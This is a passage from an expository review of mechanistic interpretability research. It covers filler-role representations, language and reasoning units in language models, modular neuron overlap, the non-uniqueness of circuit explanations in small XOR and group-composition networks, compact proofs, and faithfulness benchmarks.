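dogs chase cats: dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows of the grid. The words are the same but the results differ. In a real network, the grid would be stretched and rotated into a long list of numbers in which nobody could see the pattern.

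Using separate vectors for fillers (here, words) and roles requires fewer vectors than giving each combination, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object", its own ordinary feature. For 10,000 words and 10 roles, it takes 10,010 vectors instead of 100,000 features.

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues built a model that encodes its input purely as fillers and roles, and trained it to approximate the states of an existing network. When they replaced the network's original states with these approximations, its output changed little, if at all. This held both in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in large language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, which they studied in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They also edited the structure. After they moved *clever* from the subject to the object in the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network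 behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

Such a close imitation shows that fillers and roles are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but another kind of structure might reproduce it too. Testing new combinations is more informative. McCoy and colleagues trained the imitation on sentences in which *scientist* appeared but was never the subject, and it still produced suitable states when *scientist* was the subject. A dictionary with a separate entry for every pairing would have had no entry for *scientist* as subject.

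## Separate networks for language and reasoning inside language models

Attention heads, neurons and features are small parts of a model, but the human brain also has much larger divisions. Neuroscientists have identified a language network, a multiple-demand network that responds to difficult tasks such as logic and reading computer code, and a theory-of-mind network that responds when people think about what others believe or want. Another network responds when people judge how objects will move or fall. Some patients with damage confined to the language network have severe trouble with language but can still do arithmetic and work out what other people believe.

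*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses evidence of this kind to distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal skills, such as grammar, depend on the language network. Functional skills, such as reasoning or understanding a social situation, draw on other networks too. A language model needs both kinds of skill to predict the next token, but its designers don't usually build separate parts for them. Researchers disagree about whether such parts develop during training.

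### Language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied neuroscientists' language localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words. Their "units" are the numbers in the model's state after each layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to compare each unit's activations on the sentences with its activations on the invented words. They defined the model's language units as the 1% whose activations were most clearly higher on the sentences.

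The researchers then ablated these units by setting them to zero. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and still did when they ablated the same number of random units. Without its language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, ablating just 0.125% of the units noticeably lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does.

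Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest a less interesting explanation. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A localizer that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these units, and disturbing them can ruin a model's performance in general. Randomly chosen sets of units would seldom include many of them. A model that can only write "foolfool" can't answer an arithmetic question either, so its collapse does not show that the missing units were specific to language. However, in AlKhamissi's experiments, removing units harmed the ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable much more than the ability to judge whether a passage answers a question, which a general breakdown would not explain so easily.

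### Units for mathematics and for other minds

The same method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for mathematical reasoning in only three of ten models and for theory of mind in only four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, made a larger attempt with 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs. A false-belief story might be about a man who doesn't know that someone has moved his keys, and a photograph story might be about a picture of a room taken before someone rearranged it. Both require tracking outdated information, but only the first is about what someone believes. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones.

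Zeroing the top 1% of units did not hurt performance on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematics benchmarks significantly more than zeroing random units or the units with the lowest activation. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the low-activation units hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the supposed mathematics units. Zeroing the mathematics units also hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did.

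Twenty stories is a very small sample for choosing among more than 100,000 units. The method always picks 1% of the units, even if none is truly selective, so many of those it picks could be chance results, like the points that appeared active in the dead salmon's brain.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used far more material, about 1,400 stories and questions modelled on ones from brain-scanning studies. They tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Ablating the selected units in 20 models lowered accuracy on both, by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics on the scale of their statistical analysis. Ablating control units caused losses only 0.06 and 0.07 smaller, so about three-quarters of the damage was not specific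 to the selected units.

The ablations also impaired the models' ability to track which object is in which box, to a similar degree. The selected units may therefore help a model track where objects are, which is also necessary for understanding a story about misplaced keys. Across 48 models, scores on theory of mind and pragmatics correlated at 0.68, but a general factor in benchmark scores would produce such a correlation even if the two abilities shared no units.

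Theory of mind may produce a weaker signal than language. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that units with similar responses lie close together, as neurons do in the brain. They measured how selective each localizer's units were for its target task. Selectivity was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.15 for theory of mind.

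### Choosing neurons by their effect

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports much clearer divisions. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which they assigned to four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Co-author Evelina Fedorenko also did much of the work on the human language network.

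Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "86 + 15 =" becomes "86 + 16 =", and "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" becomes the same question about losing. Han's team used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the right answer:

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × slope

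The slope is how much the model's margin for the original answer over the alternative changes per unit of the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the original and 2 on the alternative, and the slope is 0.1, its score is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. A neuron whose activation changes by 30 but whose slope is zero scores 0, although a localizer based on activity might rank it first.

For each task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When a clustering program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

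The scores are estimates, because the slope may change with the activation, so the researchers also checked the neurons by activation patching. To test whether the neurons for a grammar task matter for addition, they would run "86 + 15 =" but set those neurons to their activations on "86 + 16 =". They repeated this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain.

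| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

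The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant, so the theory-of-mind network is the least certain of the four. The neurons for different domains lie largely in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appear in the early layers. Any networks they form are therefore intermingled, unlike separate regions of cortex.

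### The comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain have similar wording, which might produce the pattern without any reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which handles grammar but fails at most of the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time in the language tasks, but only 3–9% of the time in the other domains, where random choices would give 25%. It usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

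The tasks and the method alone therefore do not produce the full pattern. But the method has little to measure if a model does not distinguish between two versions of a problem, so GPT-2's weak result would be expected even if the neuron overlap in the larger models had a simpler cause than shared reasoning.

One such reason could be the type of answer. The researchers measured activations just before the model answers. Most arithmetic tasks and several code tasks end in a number, so neurons that help produce numbers could appear on both lists. The researchers showed that similarity between prompts recovers the four domains much less well than neuron overlap does (0.39 at best, against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), but they did not compare the answers. Problems that mix the domains would be a better test. For example, researchers could tell a model that Ali will be happy only if a bill is under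 20 and that the bill is 9 + 8, then ask how Ali feels. If the arithmetic neurons still matter when the answer is an emotion, they do more than produce numbers.

### Why the results conflict

Jamaa's team selected units by activity, whereas Han's selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. A unit can respond strongly to stories about beliefs without influencing what the model says about them. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show that the selection method can reverse a result. They looked for neurons specific to English or Chinese and found an asymmetry between the two languages, but its direction flipped when they ranked neurons by activity instead of estimated effect.

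The ablations also differed. Jamaa's team zeroed 1% of the numbers in the model's states, each of which can contain contributions from many earlier layers. Han's team changed only 0.1% of neurons, replacing their activations with ones that point towards a particular wrong answer. This exaggerates the losses relative to zeroing. In one model, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' activations lowered performance within the domain by 32.9 points, while zeroing them lowered it by 6.2. Zeroing lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points, so the type of ablation affects the size of the losses more than their distribution across domains.

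Han's tests were also closer to the tasks used to choose the neurons. Han's team used pairs of short problems that differed in one detail and kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly in both versions. Jamaa's team used 20 short stories to choose units, then tested them on separate benchmarks, some with complex narratives or conversations between several characters. The selection method is more likely than poor stimuli alone to explain the failure, because Tsvilodub's much larger set of stimuli still produced small effects. Researchers could test this by using both methods to choose equal numbers of neurons in the same models, then ablating them in the same way and measuring the effects on the same tasks.

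### How separate are the networks?

An overlap of 12.9% is much smaller than one would expect of a "network". If two tasks each have 2,000 top neurons and share 457 of them, their overlap is 457/(4,000 − 457), or 12.9%. So a task typically shares only about 23% of its top neurons with another task in the same domain. Tasks in different domains would share about 117 neurons, and two random lists about 2. Related tasks do tend to share neurons, but no common set does most of the computation for a whole domain.

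Formal reasoning also dominates the averages, because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. If each domain counts equally, the overlap within domains falls to 11.4% and the accuracy loss to 19.1 points. Some tasks are nearly the same. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each posed once in digits and once in words. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, and three of those five test whether a word like *this* or *these* matches its noun.

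In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) show how much such similarities can raise overlap. They compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences to find the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Two tests of agreement between a noun and a word like *this* differed only in which of the two words changed, and they shared 86% of their units. Different kinds of agreement shared 15–23%, while agreement and other kinds of grammar shared 6–8%. Within some linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, the tests had hardly any units in common. These results are better evidence for a group of units for agreement than for a single language network.

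Near-duplicate tasks are unlikely to account for all of Han's result, since the researchers report that mathematics and code share more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do. Recalculating the average without pairs of tasks of the same type would show how much near-duplicates affect it.

The separation also depends on how many neurons one counts. When the count included the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In the one model where the researchers repeated the ablations at this cutoff, the losses were 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. The most influential neurons are therefore fairly specialised, but many others contribute to several domains.

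This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found little separation. They looked for the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit had to include enough connections to recover at least 85% of the model's performance, so it couldn't consist only of the most influential ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The first figure is about 1.4 times the second, the same ratio as in Han's data at the 5% cutoff. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task.

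The division was clearer when Hanna's team ran each circuit on the other tasks. The median circuit for a formal task recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and the median functional circuit recovered 14% on another functional task. When circuits were run on tasks of the other type, the medians were 1% and 5%. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks ended up together. They argue that this test is better than counting shared connections, because a circuit does better on another task if it includes the connections most important to that task. Even so, a circuit that recovers 11% of the model's performance on another task is missing most of what that task needs.

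### Would any intelligent system divide in this way?

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because it appears in both brains and language models. They propose that specialisation prevents interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and arithmetic, learning one could disrupt the other, much as training Bullinaria's reading network on *pint* made it worse at *tint*. Brains might also specialise to save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, but that wouldn't explain specialisation in language models, whose training doesn't penalise active neurons.

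This is plausible, but the evidence for a general principle is limited. The six models are all transformers that learned from human writing, so they are not six independent cases. Arithmetic, grammar and descriptions of feelings also differ in vocabulary and in what predicts the next word, and a network might separate them for that reason, however the brain handles them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on many of their tasks in a brain scanner, so the match between the models' divisions and the brain's is partly an assumption. Researchers could test their interference hypothesis by training otherwise identical models on text in which the domains occur either together or separately. If interference during learning is the cause, models with less specialised neurons should forget more of one domain when trained further on another.

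## Small networks whose explanations can all be counted

When researchers find a circuit or a group of specialised neurons in a language model, they rarely know how many other explanations would have passed the same tests, because a large model has too many possible explanations to check. In a network with only a few neurons, a computer can check every possible explanation.

### What it takes for an explanation to be identifiable

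An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of evidence. The idea comes from statistics. If the data depend only on the sum of two unknown quantities, no amount of data can determine either one, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 5 and 5.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to neural networks. They require an explanation to specify which algorithm a network carries out and where in the network each step happens. They count two explanations as conflicting if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but differ in the algorithm or the location. For example, two different wiring diagrams for the same engine conflict, but a description of a car doesn't conflict with a description of its engine.

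### One tiny network, 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, and the researchers used two methods to look for the one the network uses.

One way was to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate that matched each neuron's behaviour, counting activations above a cutoff as 1. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

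The other way was to choose an algorithm first and then search for neurons that carry it out. The test is causal alignment, which means that the algorithm and the network respond in the same way to matching interventions. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one input is 1, and not both". For the inputs (1, 1), the step "not both" gives 0, so the answer is 0. Replacing that 0 with the step's value for (0, 1), which is 1, changes the answer to 1. To make the matching change in the network, an experimenter can run it on (1, 1) but give the "not both" neurons the activations they had on (0, 1). The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm.

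### Two formulas for the same circuit

The researchers list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network of the same size. In two of these, the first layer has neurons for *P* ("not both inputs are 1") and *Q* ("neither input is 1"), and the next layer has neurons for *R* ("if *P* then *Q*") and *S* ("*P* or *Q*").

| Inputs A and B | P | Q | R | S | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
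| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interpretations differ in what the output neuron does. In one it computes "not *R*", and in the other "not (if *S* then *R*)", which is the same as "*S* and not *R*". Written out in full, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", the two formulas are

¬(¬(A ∧ B) → ¬(A ∨ B))

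¬((¬(A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) → (¬(A ∧ B) → ¬(A ∨ B)))

They give different answers only if *R* and *S* are both 0, and no input produces that combination. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to force both neurons to 0.

Other interpretations come from the choice of cutoff. The neuron that computes "not both" with a cutoff of −0.003 computes "neither" with a cutoff of 0.321. Its activation must therefore have three levels, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The neuron is ambiguous only because the researchers limited the explanations to two-valued gates. "This neuron tracks how many inputs are 1" would describe it better. Some of the algorithms that aligned perfectly also hardly differ. "At least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps. The totals are therefore higher than the number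 of really different explanations, but 85 circuits with different neurons or connections would still remain.

### More neurons, more tasks

As Méloux and colleagues increased each middle layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network with at least one explanation had exactly one circuit interpretation.

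Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose to four, and then did not change significantly. The number probably fell because a network with more tasks has fewer spare neurons. Language models have far more tasks than these networks but also far more neurons, so we can't tell from this result which effect is stronger in them.

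Choosing the smallest circuit does not identify the right explanation when either of two parts is enough on its own, because there are then two smallest circuits and neither describes the whole mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that forcing one part to a particular value does identify the right explanation in such a case, because only the circuit with both parts predicts every result correctly. More interventions can therefore reduce the number of explanations, although the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed an intervention test.

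Larger models also have multiple explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* attributes this to the enormous number of possible circuits, some of which are bound to add up to nearly the same output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models answering questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

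### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR network, researchers matched the steps of an algorithm to whole neurons. But a network may represent something as a pattern across many neurons, so researchers often recode a layer's activations, make the swap in the recoded numbers and then convert them back. In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the recoding can be any reversible function. They proved that one can then align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

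- One could put all the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer responds to different inputs with different activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because a flexible enough recoding can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so the recoding can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm would have at that step, and store it in a convenient place. After a swap, it can produce a pattern of activations that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The recoding therefore carries out the algorithm regardless of what the network does.

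Such recodings can also be learned in practice. For the task of choosing between two names, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible recoding aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, so the last assumption may not be necessary in practice. The alignment did poorly on names that had not appeared in its training, so testing on new material can expose some of these false matches.

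A stricter remedy is to limit the recoding to linear functions, which can only form weighted sums. Suppose a layer only copies the inputs A and B. A non-linear recoding could compute XOR from those copies, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the layer had computed it. No weighted sum of A and B with a single cutoff gives XOR, so a linear recoding would not find XOR in that layer. In the name task, linear alignment improved during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope.

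Using a linear recoding means assuming that networks represent the relevant quantities linearly. If they don't, a failed alignment could mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it uses it in a form the recoding can't recover. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent some things non-linearly. They also point out that the assumption is hard to test with a method that relies on it.

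*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that unless researchers fix the algorithm's variables and restrict the alignments they allow, any two networks with the same behaviour will count as having the same explanation. An explanation would then add nothing to a description of the behaviour, just as saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue" adds nothing to saying that it causes sleep.

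### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

Two research teams reached different conclusions about how one small type of network works. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to find the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles and therefore 14,400 pairs, few enough to test them all. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles a group because any two combine into another and each can be undone.

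Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network by representation theory. This branch of mathematics assigns each member *a* of a group a matrix ρ(*a*), a square grid of numbers, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. They proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
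2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c* and "tr" means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. In the simpler case of adding hours on a clock, each matrix is a rotation and the score is 2 cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)). For 9 + 5, the score is 2 for two o'clock, 1.73 for one and three o'clock, and −2 for eight o'clock.

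In a network that combined shuffles, two scoring functions of this kind accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. The network's error even fell when the researchers kept only those two functions.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1 form a coset. In their example, a neuron adds one number from each shuffle:

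| Middle position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the first shuffle moves the card from position 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second shuffle moves a card from here to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If a card goes from position 5 to position 2 and then to position 1, the neuron adds −2 and 2 and stays at zero. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, so firing means that the combined shuffle does not move the card from position 5 to position 1. Negative sums become zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to detect those cases. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and knowing whether the combined shuffle makes each of these moves is enough to identify it.

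Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of neurons responded at least partly by coset, and usually almost perfectly. Removing the rest left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. When they made negative sums count as positive, so that a neuron would fire whenever its two numbers did not cancel, accuracy remained perfect and the error fell further, as expected under the coset account. They could not find the matrix multiplication Chughtai and colleagues had described, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They also showed that counting the cosets two shuffles share produces scores like those Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

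### How compact proofs exposed the gaps

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had specified when a neuron's two numbers should cancel, but not what they should be otherwise. The network would make mistakes if the numbers also nearly cancelled for many wrong combinations.

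The account by Wu and colleagues combines the two. With four cards, one can picture a tetrahedron with one corner for each card. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners in the same way. With five cards, the most common case has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points, including pairs that repeat a point. This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, since the less common one needs at least 10 points, and so at least 100 neurons.

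Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should shorten the calculation, because it identifies cases that must all have the same result.

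The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best. It then calculates how much the real network's deviations could reduce that lead at most. If the lead is 10 and the deviations could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof guarantees nothing for that input. The guaranteed accuracy is the proportion of inputs for which the lead is larger than the greatest possible reduction.

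Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose mean accuracy was 100% when tested on every input. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for each network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for most of the rest. Computing this guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. The researchers found that many of the networks where the new account failed really did differ from it, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

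Interventions had not revealed these gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation than these interventions, though it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since another might support an equally good proof. A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves open. Small unexplained errors can also add up until they exceed the lead. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies this as a major obstacle even in a one-layer transformer.

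Later work has supported parts of both original accounts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron towards a single representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). The proof covers an approximation to early training in networks whose neurons square their input, unlike the neurons in the disputed networks. It explains why Chughtai and colleagues found representations in the neurons, but does not establish whether the network multiplies matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset account to networks that add numbers on a clock. Many neurons in these networks do not match exact cosets, so the paper proposes approximate cosets.

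### Networks with a mechanism known in advance

Researchers can avoid such disputes by choosing the mechanism before building the network. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. These weights look unlike those of ordinary networks, so the InterpBench collection uses further training to produce more realistic ones. This training rewards a network for responding to interventions as the program would, and penalises contributions from parts that should not be involved.

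In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness, the usual score for how well a circuit reproduces the full model's output when signals from outside the circuit are replaced with others. They used ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits in ordinary language models. They swapped some parts of each known circuit for others without changing its size, then checked whether faithfulness was higher for the circuit that matched the model's answers more often on new prompts.

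Faithfulness scores often favoured the worse circuit. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. Setting the signals to zero was much less reliable. In one network, when the known mechanism was compared with an altered circuit, the one that reproduced the model's answers less well, by 61 percentage points on average, scored higher 72% of the time. The problem also affected circuits that automated methods had found for the same four tasks as the published circuits. With replacement signals from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2–24.4% of these pairs, depending on the method.

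Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacement signals, which put the remaining parts in conditions that would not normally occur. They selected 100 wrong choices and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the original signals. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows that the signals can determine which circuit is chosen, but not that every restoration helps. They also judge circuits by behaviour, and a circuit could give the right answers in a different way from the model.

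When researchers know a network's mechanism, they can also grade explanations of what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language models 84 circuits, mostly with one or two parts, and let them run their own experiments. The best model put 79% of the parts in the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. The best score for identifying the whole circuit's task was 83%, but the best score for describing the individual parts was only 0.59 out of 1. The models had examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes work out the task without understanding the parts.

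These tests have their own identifiability problem. The designers know that one program describes the network correctly, because they trained the network to match it, but they do not know whether another program would describe the network equally well.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

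The comparison only works if the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything anyone might want to know. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but the two XOR formulas give different outputs when *R* and *S* are both 0. This doesn't matter to someone who only uses the network as it is, but it could matter to someone who wants to modify it, since a change to the earlier neurons might make both 0. A safety researcher trying to predict a language model's behaviour in a new situation has the same problem, because explanations that make the same predictions for all the tested prompts may make different ones for others.

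Whether real circuits differ in this way seems to depend on how researchers obtain them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits that were interchangeable. In that case the pragmatic reply is convincing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make during an analysis, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. A company that had to explain its model to a regulator could then submit quite different explanations depending on how its researchers did the analysis. The pragmatic reply also requires a reliable way to measure how useful an explanation is, but Geng and colleagues show that the most common measure can favour the worse circuit.

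A sensible compromise is to report what all the surviving explanations have in common. In all 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit, one neuron in the first layer computes "not both" and the other computes "neither", although the interpretations differ on which neuron computes which and on what the later neurons do. Similarly, nearly all the simulated versions of the crab's stomach circuit that worked had a weak synapse from LP to PY.
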